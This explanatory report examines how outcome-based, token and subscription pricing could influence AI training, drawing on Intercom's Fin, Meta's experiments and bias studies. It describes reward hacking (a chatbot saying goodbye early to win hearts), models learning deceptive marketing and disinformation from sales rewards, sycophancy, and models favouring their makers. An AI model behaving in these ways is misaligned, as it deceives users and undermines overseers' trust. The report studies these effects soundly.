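# How outcome-based pricing could shape AI models' behaviour toward users

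## What does it mean to charge for an AI's results, and who does it?

Outcome-based pricing means that customers pay for an AI product only when it produces an agreed result. The result can be a support question that the AI settles without human help, a sale that it brings about, or a piece of software that works. AI companies have mostly charged either a flat monthly or yearly subscription or a fee for each unit of text that the AI reads or writes. Both remain more common, but outcome-based pricing has spread quickly since 2025, and some of the largest AI companies now offer it.

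How a company earns its money gives it reasons to build its product in certain ways. People have long worried about this with lawyers who take a share of the damages, financial advisers who live on commissions and social networks that sell attention. With AI, the added worry is that a company can retrain a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and so change how the model treats millions of people at once. Whether revenue actually affects how companies train their models is mostly an open question. Few companies charged for results before 2025, so there is little direct evidence from deployed systems.

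Four roles recur in these deals. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. The vendor sells a service that runs on the model, and may also have trained it. The buyer pays the vendor. The user talks to the model or is affected by its answers. The roles can overlap. For example, someone who subscribes to ChatGPT is both buyer and user, and OpenAI is both vendor and developer.

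### What sets off a payment

Forms of revenue differ mainly in what triggers a payment. Subscribers pay at regular intervals, while customers on usage-based pricing pay for processing, which vendors usually count in tokens, the units of text that models read and write. Each token is about a short word or part of one. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) reports that an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, uses roughly a thousand times as many tokens as a chat reply, and that the number can vary thirtyfold between runs of the same task. The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* describes an extreme case in which one developer ran a hundred agents in parallel and used $1.3 million worth of OpenAI tokens in thirty days. Under token billing, the buyer owes such sums whether or not the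 work succeeds.

A success fee is due only when the AI achieves the result. Commissions, royalties and advertising bring in money from other people's business. A commission comes from a seller's sale, a royalty from the income earned by something the AI helped create, and advertising revenue from firms that want attention.

| Form of revenue | What makes a payment fall due | Priced example |
|---|---|---|
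| Subscription | A new month or year begins | Invented figures: $20 a month for one person's access |
| Per token | The model reads or writes text | Nexithon Technologies gives $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in 2023, or six cents for an answer of 1,000 tokens |
| Success fee | The AI achieves a result that both sides defined beforehand | The Next Web gives $0.99 for each conversation that Fin, a customer support agent, resolves |
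| Commission | A sale goes through | Invented figures: a shop pays 5% on an $80 pair of shoes, or $4 |
| Royalty | Something the AI helped create brings in income | Invented figures: 2% of a drug's sales of $500 million a year, or $10 million every year |
| Advertising | A person sees or clicks an advert | Invented figures: $10 per thousand views, or one cent a view |

Charging per completed task falls between charging for text and charging for success, and Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook* lists it as a separate business model. Under this model, customers can pay for a task that the AI completed but that still failed. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, launched its Agentforce AI agents at $2 per conversation, and charged for every 24-hour session whether or not the agent had solved anything. Customers found this expensive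 and impossible to forecast, according to The Next Web. Salesforce then introduced credits that work out at about 10 cents for each action an agent takes, including failed actions. HubSpot, a competitor, moved towards charging for results in April 2026. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that HubSpot replaced a charge of $1.00 per conversation with one of $0.50 per resolved conversation.

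A vendor that charges only for successes bears the cost of the failures. In Rike and Buchanan's example, an agent handles 10,000 conversations a month, which cost the vendor ten cents each, or $1,000 in all, and the vendor charges $0.99 per resolution. If the agent resolves 40% of the conversations, the vendor bills $3,960 and keeps $2,960. If it resolves 25%, the vendor bills $2,475 and keeps $1,475, about half as much for the same number of conversations.

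Intercom, which built Fin and has since taken its name, charged $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21. Its executives say the losses later turned into healthy margins, mostly because Fin's resolution rate rose from about 35% to about 65%. The company has never published the cost figures that would confirm this, but the explanation makes sense because each additional conversation that counts as resolved brings in a fee at almost no extra cost.

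### Who pays and who talks to the AI

A buyer and a vendor can agree on a price that suits them both but leaves out a third party. For example, an online shoe shop might rent a support agent from a vendor at $1 per resolved conversation. The shop is the buyer. A shopper whose $120 boots arrived with a split sole asks the agent for her money back. She is the user, and she has no contract with the vendor and probably does not know its name. If all goes well, the agent checks the order and refunds her. She is satisfied, the vendor earns its dollar, and the shop saves an employee's time. That saving can be large. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom's chief executive has put the full cost of a human resolution at $26.

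Now suppose the agent persuades the shopper to accept a $30 voucher, although the shop's own terms entitle her to a full refund. The shop saves $90 as well as the employee's time. The conversation ends without a human stepping in, so the vendor still earns its full dollar even though the shopper has lost out.

The shop has its own reasons to care, because the customer may buy her next boots elsewhere or leave an angry review. But such losses come late, the shop may never trace them to the chat, and the vendor shares in them only if the contract says so. Much therefore depends on how the two companies define a resolution, and vendors define it differently. Fin treats a customer's silence for 24 hours as an assumed resolution, while Zendesk, another support vendor, has a language model check the conversation. Wilkinson (2026), in *Salesforce’s Outcome-Based Pricing*, writes that the definition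 of the outcome "becomes the entire contract". He advises buyers to settle quality thresholds and safeguards for the customer's experience before they agree to pay. That is sound advice for buyers, but it protects users only to the extent that buyers ask for such terms.

How far removed the buyer is from the user depends on the form of revenue. People who pay for their own subscriptions are both buyer and user. When an employer buys a coding agent, the engineers who use it do not pay for it, but they can tell the employer when it is bad. With advertising and commissions, the buyer is far removed from the user, because the money comes from a firm that wants to influence what the user does next.

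### The arrangements on offer in late 2026

OpenAI's move has drawn the most notice. In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that the company had in recent months begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support interaction. OpenAI had not announced the option. The Next Web, which had not independently verified the report, noted that the customers, terms and prices were unknown.

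The report matters mainly because OpenAI trains the models it sells. A support vendor often rents at least some of its AI from a developer. Fin, for example, at one time spent $250,000 a month on summaries written by a GPT model, according to Rike and Buchanan. If such a vendor fails to resolve a conversation, it loses its fee, but the developer is still paid for the tokens. When OpenAI itself sells the result, it loses money on a failed attempt and can also retrain the model.

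Salesforce has been more open. On its 26 August earnings call, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, told analysts that customers could pay by user, by agent, by consumption or by outcome (Salesforce, 2026). He distinguished a transaction outcome, such as one finished piece of business, from a business outcome, such as higher revenue. 董's *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI*, describes custom contracts that tie the fee either to the extra revenue that salespeople bring in with the AI's help or to the money that a customer saves by automating its support. According to that account, Benioff wants to charge $2 because Salesforce helped the customer earn $20 or $40, and no longer just because an agent handled a number of calls.

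At the time, for example, Salesforce was negotiating a deal with a large American digital platform that had signed up merchants who were not selling anything. The platform was using an Agentforce agent to get them trading, and the agent held 1,500 interactions a day. Miguel Milano, Salesforce's chief operating officer, told the analysts that the company was offering the platform either an outcome-based deal or an agreement for unlimited use. The merchants are the users here, and the AI contacts them to change what they do, although they did not ask for help. If the fee depended on their trading, Salesforce would be paid for persuading them.

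Such contracts can also lead to disputes over who deserves credit for a result. The payments company Stripe, which 董 cites, warns that customers may question whether the software vendor caused a rise in sales, since it may have come from a change in the product, a marketing campaign or the season. That may be one reason business outcomes remain a small part of what Salesforce sells. S&P Global (2026) reports that the company is expanding consumption and outcome-based pricing, but that more than 95% of its revenue remains ratable, meaning that Salesforce books it evenly over the life of a contract. Benioff conceded on the August call that Salesforce was "still trapped in some ways in old per user pricing models". Outsiders will now find it harder to follow any change. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the company's results of 2 December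 left out Agentforce's revenue and gave the number of tasks its agents had completed, 7.2 billion in the quarter.

Cognition, which makes the software-engineering agent Devin, offers something closer to a warranty. Its customers still pay for usage, but with a guarantee that Wu (2026) set out on 4 June in *AI should earn its keep*. A second AI agent reviews each finished Devin session and estimates whether it produced anything useful and, if so, how many hours a human engineer would have needed for the same work. Code that the customer's engineers did not merge into their software counts as not useful. Near the end of the annual contract, Cognition converts the hours into dollars at a standard global rate and compares the total with what the customer consumed. If the total is lower, Cognition makes up the difference, up to $10 million.

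According to Cognition's *The AI Productivity Guarantee*, the compensation comes as credits for further use of Devin, and only large customers who meet certain technical and other conditions qualify. Cognition's own software also does the measuring. Cognition checked the software's estimates against those of its customers' engineers. It concedes that no single estimate is perfect but expects errors to average out over many tasks. Even an accurate estimate of engineering hours would be only a proxy for value to the business, and Wu acknowledges that it cannot replace an assessment of what each task was worth.

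Anthropic is involved in outcome-based pricing through a joint venture, Ode. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*, reported in July that Anthropic and the investment firm Blackstone had started the $1.5 billion company, which puts AI to work inside other businesses. By November Ode was pushing for payment by results, according to the headline of The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. But fewer than 10% of its several dozen clients pay performance-based bonuses, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026). This source is a French summary written by AI agents, so the figure deserves some caution.

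Most of Ode's clients pay a fixed fee for custom software, which they own and may resell without owing a royalty. LogicGate, which makes risk-management software, paid a few million dollars for an agent that cut the time needed to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer. LogicGate now sells that agent to other companies and keeps the proceeds, whereas a royalty would have earned Ode money on every sale.

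### How common is it?

The best available count comes from ICONIQ, an investment firm that twice a year surveys about 300 executives at software companies with AI products. In its *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), published in July, 23% of companies used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. Consumption-based pricing rose from 35% to 42% over the same period. Subscriptions barely changed, from 58% in the January edition, *2026 State of AI*, to 57% in the July figures that the trade site SaaStr quotes.

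An earlier SaaStr article puts the outcome-based share at 2% in the second quarter of 2025. A jump from 2% to 18% in about half a year is so steep that some of it may come from a change in the sample or the question. The rise from 18% to 23% is more reliable because ICONIQ adjusted for differences between the companies that answered in each round.

These percentages add up to more than 100 because companies use an average of 1.7 forms of pricing. A company that charges one client for results can therefore count the same as one that charges every client that way, and the survey doesn't report what share of revenue comes from each form. In addition, 87% of the respondents are in North America. Rike and Buchanan cite a lower figure from an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who found outcome-based pricing in only 13% of sellers' service agreements.

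The research firm Futurum found in May 2026 that 43% of buyers prefer to pay by consumption and 27% by outcome, The Next Web reports. Decagon, which sells AI support agents, lets customers choose, and the vast majority pay per conversation rather than per resolution.

Payment by results has joined older forms of revenue without replacing them, often within the same company. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), lists subscriptions for individuals and workplaces, usage-based charges, and a free tier supported by advertising and shopping. She expects licensing, outcome-based pricing and intellectual property agreements to follow as AI enters fields such as drug discovery. OpenAI could then collect a monthly fee from one person, advertising revenue from another person's use, token charges from a software firm and success fees from a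 large company, all for closely related models, so any pressure that revenue puts on those models would come from a mix of sources.

### How developers shape a model's behaviour

A fee can change a model's behaviour only by changing what someone at the developer or vendor does. Some of the points where this could happen have technical names.

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which does not by itself make it a useful assistant. In a later stage, called post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and rewards.

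Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that uses rewards. The model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a programming task, the score might depend on whether the code passes a set of tests. Training uses only the score, not the developer's intent, so if the model finds a trick that passes the tests without solving the problem, training strengthens the trick too.

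In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a live product and compares the results. The shoe shop's vendor might give half the shoppers an agent that answers at once and the other half an agent that asks a question first, then keep whichever version did better over a week. Because the assignment is random, a large and steady difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the versions. But someone has to choose what "better" means, which could be more correct refunds, higher ratings from shoppers, or more conversations for which the vendor can bill.

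Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests. For example, a chatbot might praise a business plan that assumes every website visitor will buy something, or apologise for a correct answer and withdraw it because the user objected. Being polite is not sycophancy, and neither is agreeing with a user who is right. Users may well enjoy sycophantic exchanges, rate them highly and come back the next day, so a company that looks only at ratings and return visits can mistake flattery for good service.

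## How can a source of revenue reach a model's training?

A company's income can affect its models' behaviour in at least six ways. Some change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers. Others change only the model's instructions or which version users get.

| Route | What the company does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Rewards the model for the event that brings in money, or for a proxy (a measurable stand-in) | Good: companies describe it in deployed support and advertising products |
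| Live tests | Releases the version that does best on a commercial measure | Good: companies describe their own practice |
| User ratings | Trains the model to produce answers that users like | Good for the effect on behaviour, indirect for the link to revenue |
| Instructions and settings | Tells the model what to do, without retraining it | Good that companies do it, weak that revenue is the reason |
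| Evaluations and research goals | Decides which abilities to measure and improve | Moderate: mainly one vendor's statements |
| Favouring the maker | Possibly nothing deliberate | Good that some models do it, none on the cause |

### When the reward resembles the bill

Apex, the model that writes the Fin support agent's answers, is the closest known case of a training reward matching a price. Intercom, as the company was then called, launched Apex in March 2026 after post-training a model whose weights anyone can download on its own customer service data. According to VentureBeat, the training involved "reinforcement learning systems grounded in real resolution outcomes", and buyers would keep paying $0.99 per resolution.

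Intercom reported that Apex resolved 73.1% of conversations, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. At two million conversations a week, those two extra percentage points would bring in about $40,000 more each week, which gives Intercom a clear reason to train for resolutions. But Intercom would probably have done so under another pricing model too, since businesses buy support agents to resolve customers' problems. There is no similar model from a vendor that charges a flat fee to compare with Apex.

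Fergal Reid, the company's chief AI officer, had described its training methods a month earlier on the podcast Chain of Thought. His team built a "resolution model", which predicts whether an answer has settled the user's question. In reinforcement learning, the reward combines that prediction with scores for the answer's length and use of bullet points, and with evaluations by other language models. The reward therefore depends partly on a prediction of the event that triggers the fee. The training runs offline, so live users' reactions do not directly affect it. Reid spoke before Apex came out, so Apex's exact reward may differ.

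How training affects users depends partly on what the resolution model predicts. Reid distinguishes hard resolutions, in which the user confirms that the answer helped, from soft ones, in which the user leaves without replying. If training rewarded soft resolutions, a model could learn to make people give up. Intercom does not say which kind it rewards. Reid calls the resolution model a proxy for the real signal from users, which could mean either kind. In an earlier announcement, Fin promised models that learn from "every successful resolution", without defining success. For the newer Apex 2.0, Fin reports 8.6% more "confirmed resolutions" than for the first version. This suggests that the company cares whether users say they are satisfied, but the figure measures the finished model and does not show what training rewarded.

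Meta used data on clicks to train AdLlama, a model that suggests new wordings to advertisers, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers gathered past adverts that differed only in their text and trained a second model, called a reward model, to score text by recognising which wording had drawn more clicks per view. They then used reinforcement learning to make AdLlama more likely to write text that scored highly. In a ten-week A/B test in 2024 with almost 35,000 American advertisers, those with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view than those with an earlier model that imitated good adverts.

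Even in this case, clicks were a proxy. Advertisers mostly want purchases, but these were too rare to give a steady signal. Clicks also don't show whether people were glad they clicked. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes a method for training a model to write adverts with a higher click rate than those written by people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Meta's method would also work for customer support agents.

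Simulations suggest that such rewards can make models less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Unlike real customers, simulated ones cannot complain, return goods or sue, so the figures are a poor guide to how much deception a deployed product would show. But they do show that a model can learn to deceive even when nobody rewards deception itself.

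### Live tests and user ratings

A/B tests can favour a profitable version even if nobody trained the model for profit. Intercom runs an A/B test on every new model before release. Reid says that soft resolutions should go up and hard ones must not go down, because the company wants to avoid building "a deflection machine". Intercom cares about differences as small as a tenth of a percentage point, and its test of a switch from GPT to Claude Sonnet covered millions of interactions. Tests this large can also produce unexpected findings, such as that slower answers led to more resolutions.

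Buyers' tests also put pressure on developers. OpenAI describes how Intercom compared GPT-4 with GPT-4.1 on resolution rates and customer satisfaction before switching. Intercom had already moved its main agent from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and its co-founder Des Traynor told Fortune (2024) that Claude had the highest percentage of resolutions. A developer that charges by the token can therefore still lose a large customer over resolution rates. It is not known whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained a general model with this risk in mind.

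User ratings are less directly linked to revenue, but the best evidence of how they affect a model comes from a live product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reactions that people can give to answers from Meta's chatbot. Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. Meta treats hearts as a sign of satisfaction, but a company that earns money from active users also has a commercial reason to favour that signal.

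The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. It then made three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much hearts counted, and gave them to randomly chosen users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
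| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes kept saying goodbye to people who had not finished talking. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Both retrained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, so the training may have shortened conversations that Meta would have liked to prolong. A badly chosen proxy can harm the company as well as the user. OpenAI also had trouble with user feedback in 2025, when it withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

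### Why a measured task can crowd out an unmeasured one

Helpfulness fell in Meta's experiment even though nobody penalised it. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained a similar effect among workers. In their multitask model, a worker divides effort between tasks the employer can measure and tasks it cannot.

Suppose a human support worker has two tasks: closing conversations, which the employer counts, and checking that the answers are right, which it cannot see. Write *a* for the effort that goes into closing, *b* for the effort that goes into checking, and *p* for the bonus on each unit of closing. The worker also gets some satisfaction, *m*, from each unit of either task. Effort is tiring, and its total cost is *C*(*a*, *b*). The worker chooses *a* and *b* to maximise

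(*m* + *p*)*a* + *mb* − *C*(*a*, *b*).

The worker therefore puts effort into each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. For closing, that means a marginal cost of *m* + *p*, and for checking a marginal cost of *m*. (Holmström and Milgrom's full version adds random errors in measurement and the worker's dislike of risk, which affect how large a bonus the employer should offer.)

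Let *m* be 6 and let the cost be ½*a*² + ½*b*² + ½*ab*. Without a bonus, the worker puts 4 units into each task. A bonus of 3 raises closing to 8 units and cuts checking to 2, and a bonus of 6 raises closing to 12 and cuts checking to 0.

Checking falls because the last part of the cost, ½*ab*, makes it more tiring the more conversations the worker closes. Economists call such tasks substitutes. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that tasks can also be complements, meaning that effort on one makes the other easier. If neither task made the other harder or easier, the worker would keep putting 6 units into checking whatever the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure and competes with a measured one, an employer may do better to pay a weak bonus or a fixed salary.

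*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the theory to trained models. Each quality of an answer has a true importance, *w*, and the training score may give it a different weight, *r*. λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the score drives behaviour. The model acts as if a measured quality had the weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)*w*. Since a model has limited computation for each answer, using more of it on one quality leaves less for the others.

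For example, suppose two qualities are equally important, each with a *w* of 1. The score measures only the first and gives it an *r* of 2, and λ is ½. The effective weights are then 1.5 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the resources spent on it, the model puts 90% of its resources into the measured quality and 10% into the other, although an even split would be best.

Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, unmeasured qualities never get more than the ideal share and usually get less. They call this inevitable, but they are comparing the trained model with a perfect one, and a model can fall short of perfection and still treat users better than it did before training. Measured and unmeasured qualities also don't always compete in practice. Fin reports that Apex 2.0 resolves more conversations than its predecessor and makes 16.5% fewer hallucinations (false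 statements that a model invents). Accurate answers tend to settle questions, so accuracy and resolution often improve together.

The analogy with a worker holds for behaviour but not for motives. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, so a quality that the score misses can suffer. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) notes that economists speak of moral hazard when an action is burdensome to the person taking it and hard for others to observe. But nobody pays a language model, and it can neglect checking without finding it tiring. If Fin's vendor doubled its fee and left the reward alone, training would produce the same model, whereas changing the reward would produce a different model even if the fee stayed the same.

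But the vendor does get paid. It can spend its effort on resolutions it can bill for and neglect harms that no one measures, so Holmström and Milgrom's theory applies to it quite directly. The vendor also has more control over a model than an employer has over a worker. It can read the model's answers in bulk and change the reward, as Meta's researchers did when they varied the weight on hearts.

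### Instructions, settings and research goals

Retraining takes time and money, but a company can change a model's behaviour quickly by editing its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites a case from February 2025. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, acknowledged a change to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, that blocked sources saying Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The edit protected Musk's reputation and had no obvious link to revenue, but a company could promote a product in the same way.

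The vendor of a support agent normally loses its fee when the agent brings in a human, so the rules for when to do so are the ones to watch. Reid says his team long wrote these rules by hand in the prompt and let buyers add their own guidance. Later it trained custom models, which gave it finer control. He also says a prompt can accumulate some 50 special cases, at which point it makes more sense to train them into the model. A commercial decision first written into a prompt can therefore end up in the model's weights. There is no sign that Intercom set its rules to collect more fees, and the company says Apex hands over questions it cannot answer.

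Revenue can also influence which problems researchers work on. Intercom is aiming for a resolution rate of 100% with Fin, and has turned to complex questions because "Not all resolutions are equal". Its *Announcing Fin Apex* credits the model's success to private evaluations built on billions of data points from customer service. Intercom expects the big AI developers to need such evaluations too, and to buy them or the companies that own them. If so, models will improve fastest at work that someone already pays for and keeps good records of.

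Evaluations also depend on which failures get reported. When a business reports a hallucination, Reid's team adds it to the tests for later models. A shop will probably notice if its agent invents a refund policy. It is less likely to hear about a shopper who accepted a voucher when she was owed a refund, so that kind of failure is less likely to be added to the tests this way.

### Models that favour their makers

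A model might also serve its developer's interests without being instructed to. Finke and Casper tested this with 21 models from seven companies and 206 news stories that each reflected badly on one of those companies. They gave the models the stories with 25 prompts. In some, they asked the model to summarise the story or judge whether its author was fair. In others, they asked what the user should do, such as whether to boycott the company and cancel a subscription. Other language models then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for its tone, substance and completeness, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. They had publicly registered their method in advance.

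Raw averages would be misleading, since some stories are more damning than others and some models are kinder to everyone. The researchers therefore used a statistical model:

rating = overall average + effects of the model, story, judge and prompt + θ*x* + random error

Here *x* is ½ when a model discusses its own maker and −½ when it discusses another company. θ measures partiality, which is how much more favourably a company's models treat bad news about that company than the other effects would predict. It is 0 if there is no favouritism, and would be 1 if the models were as favourable as possible to their maker and as unfavourable as possible to other companies.

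| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the results for the first four companies. The effects are too small to spot in a single conversation, but some answers were strongly partial. In one of the most extreme, Claude Opus 4.7 read a blog post by a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and advised the user to keep the subscription. At each of these four companies, the newest model was the least partial, though often by a small margin. This may be because newer models have improved or because they are better at noticing a test.

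Finke and Casper offer three possible causes but cannot tell which is right. A company may have wanted this behaviour. Under Anthropic's published principles, for example, Claude should be careful about reputational and financial harm to Anthropic, though it should not put the company's interests first when it helps users. The bias may also be an accident, perhaps from training on documents written by employees who think well of their employer. Or the model may have developed, on its own, a tendency to protect its maker.

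Doubts about whether the stories were real may explain part of Anthropic's result. A keyword search flagged possible doubts of this kind in 22% of the Claude models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. Many of the stories appeared after the models' training data ended, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

The way these companies make money also doesn't obviously explain the pattern. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, which might seem to give them a stronger motive for favouritism, but their models showed none. Seven companies are too few to settle the question, and the study was not designed to compare prices. It is evidence that a model can favour its maker's interests, but not that revenue caused it to.

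### Many buyers, many prices

OpenAI's mix of subscriptions, token charges and success fees should weaken the influence of any one of them on its general-purpose models. A support vendor might like a model that ends conversations quickly, but a programmer with a difficult bug or a student who wants a patient explanation would not. If OpenAI trained its main model heavily to close support cases, it would risk losing users like the programmer and the student.

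This is a strong argument against expecting one contract to reshape a general model, but a diluted incentive can still have an effect. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness and safety had a combined weight of 1, and a weight of 0.1 on hearts was enough to change the chatbot's behaviour measurably. Different sources of revenue can also create the same incentive. Subscriptions and advertising, for example, both reward a company when people keep coming back.

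Dilution protects users least when a model is used for only one task. About a week after releasing Apex, Intercom was using it for nearly all of Fin's English-language chats and emails, presumably most of them under the same $0.99 price. Apex may now have a wider mix of buyers. At launch it was available only through Fin, but by April other software developers could build on it directly, according to The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026). Intercom argues that general models are cleverer than customer service requires, and that a vendor with the same model as its rivals has no lasting advantage. It expects its competitors to train specialised models too, and thinks the large AI developers will have to follow.

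## Why might paying for results serve users better than paying by the token?

The case for outcome-based pricing starts with the faults of token billing and flat subscriptions. Token billing pays a vendor for volume, while a flat subscription brings in the same amount however little computing the vendor puts into each request. If pricing can influence how a company trains and runs its models, both deserve the same scrutiny as success fees.

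### What the buyer of tokens cannot see

A buyer who pays by the token sees only the answer and the bill. The vendor also sees which model wrote the answer, how long it reasoned and how many tokens it used. This gap creates moral hazard, since the vendor can profit from what the buyer cannot check. The vendor can let answers run longer than necessary, bill for more tokens than the model produced, or secretly use a cheaper model.

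*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows how a vendor could inflate the token count. A model's vocabulary contains both long and short tokens, so the same word can be split in several ways. Suppose a user asks for the oldest city in the world and the model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The vendor could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. The user sees the same text either way, so they cannot tell how many tokens the model actually generated.

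A vendor's profit is the price times the number of tokens it reports, minus the cost times the number it generates. In an invented example, a vendor charges $10 per million tokens and spends $6 to generate them. On a million tokens, it makes $4 if it reports honestly and $5 if it reports 1.1 million, so overcharging by 10% raises its profit by 25%. At a cost of $9, the same overcharge would double its profit. Price competition shrinks margins, so it makes cheating more tempting. A dishonest vendor could even advertise a price 20% below its rival's, report 25% more tokens, and earn just as much per answer while winning the rival's customers.

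One defence against inflated token counts is to make vendors disclose more. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one, and vendors commonly rule out the least likely tokens. If a bill contains a token that the model could not have drawn, the buyer can contest it. Researchers have proved that finding the longest believable way to split an answer is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But a vendor can overcharge without finding the longest split. The same researchers wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is believable, and reports the true count if it isn't.

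On 600 real chat prompts, the program overcharged users of a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B, by up to 11.2%, and the extra revenue exceeded the cost of the checking. That figure depends on settings that make the model's choice of words unusually random. The overcharge fell to 0.28% when the model could draw only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

This was a simulation, and Artola Velasco and colleagues report no vendor that does it. Doing it would break a vendor's own terms of service and could ruin its reputation, but they reply that carmakers falsified their emissions data despite the same risk to their reputations.

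### Fixing the count

They propose charging by the character. "Damascus" has eight characters however the vendor splits it, so reporting a false split earns the vendor nothing extra. They proved that if a price adds up token by token and gives vendors no reason to misreport, it must depend only on the characters in the text. To switch, a vendor multiplies its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. If a token averages four characters, for example, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters.

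The vendor's average margin stays the same, but the vendor earns more on text made of long tokens and less on text made of short ones, which includes many answers in languages other than English. With an average margin of 20%, the vendor would still have made money on 92.4% of the Llama model's answers.

Auditing is the alternative. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) describe a test that an independent auditor could run. The auditor sends the vendor one prompt after another and keeps a running score, *M*, that starts at 1. After each answer, the auditor works out *E*, the number of tokens the vendor reported minus the number the model would use on average for the same text, and updates the score:

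new *M* = old *M* × (1 + λ*E*)

Here λ is a small weight. If the vendor is honest, *E* averages zero and the score doesn't tend to rise. The chance that it ever passes 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor flags any vendor whose score passes 20. With the weight of 0.07 the researchers used for the Llama model, a vendor's score would pass 20 after 45 answers if the vendor added exactly one token to each, and after 16 if it added three. Real answers vary more than this, but in simulations the test caught dishonest vendors within about 70 answers and never flagged an honest one.

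The auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities, which developers of proprietary models may not want to share. The researchers tested the method only on small open models and on kinds of cheating they designed. However, the method can use old bills that customers have saved, so a vendor can't escape detection by stopping the cheating when an audit begins.

Both remedies make the count accurate, but neither solves the other two problems. A vendor paid by the character still earns more when its model is wordy, and users can't tell from a correct count which model did the work.

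### A subscription rewards the opposite

In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue that token billing can encourage wordiness and that subscriptions can encourage vendors to settle for lower quality. Once a subscriber has paid for the month, each further token only costs the vendor money. The paper's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

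On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort for its Opus 4.6 model from high to medium. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, a repost of the release note, lists the change for Max and Team subscribers and calls medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". Many programmers disagreed. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) describes an analysis, apparently by an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. According to the analysis, Claude no longer read several files before changing code, but edited almost at once and made more mistakes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analyst had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had also begun to hide the model's reasoning without reducing it.

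Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point to the new default and to an earlier change that let the model decide how long to think. They argue that both changes saved tokens, so users got worse work while Anthropic's profits rose. They offer this as preliminary evidence that AI agents, or the companies behind them, act to make as much money as possible.

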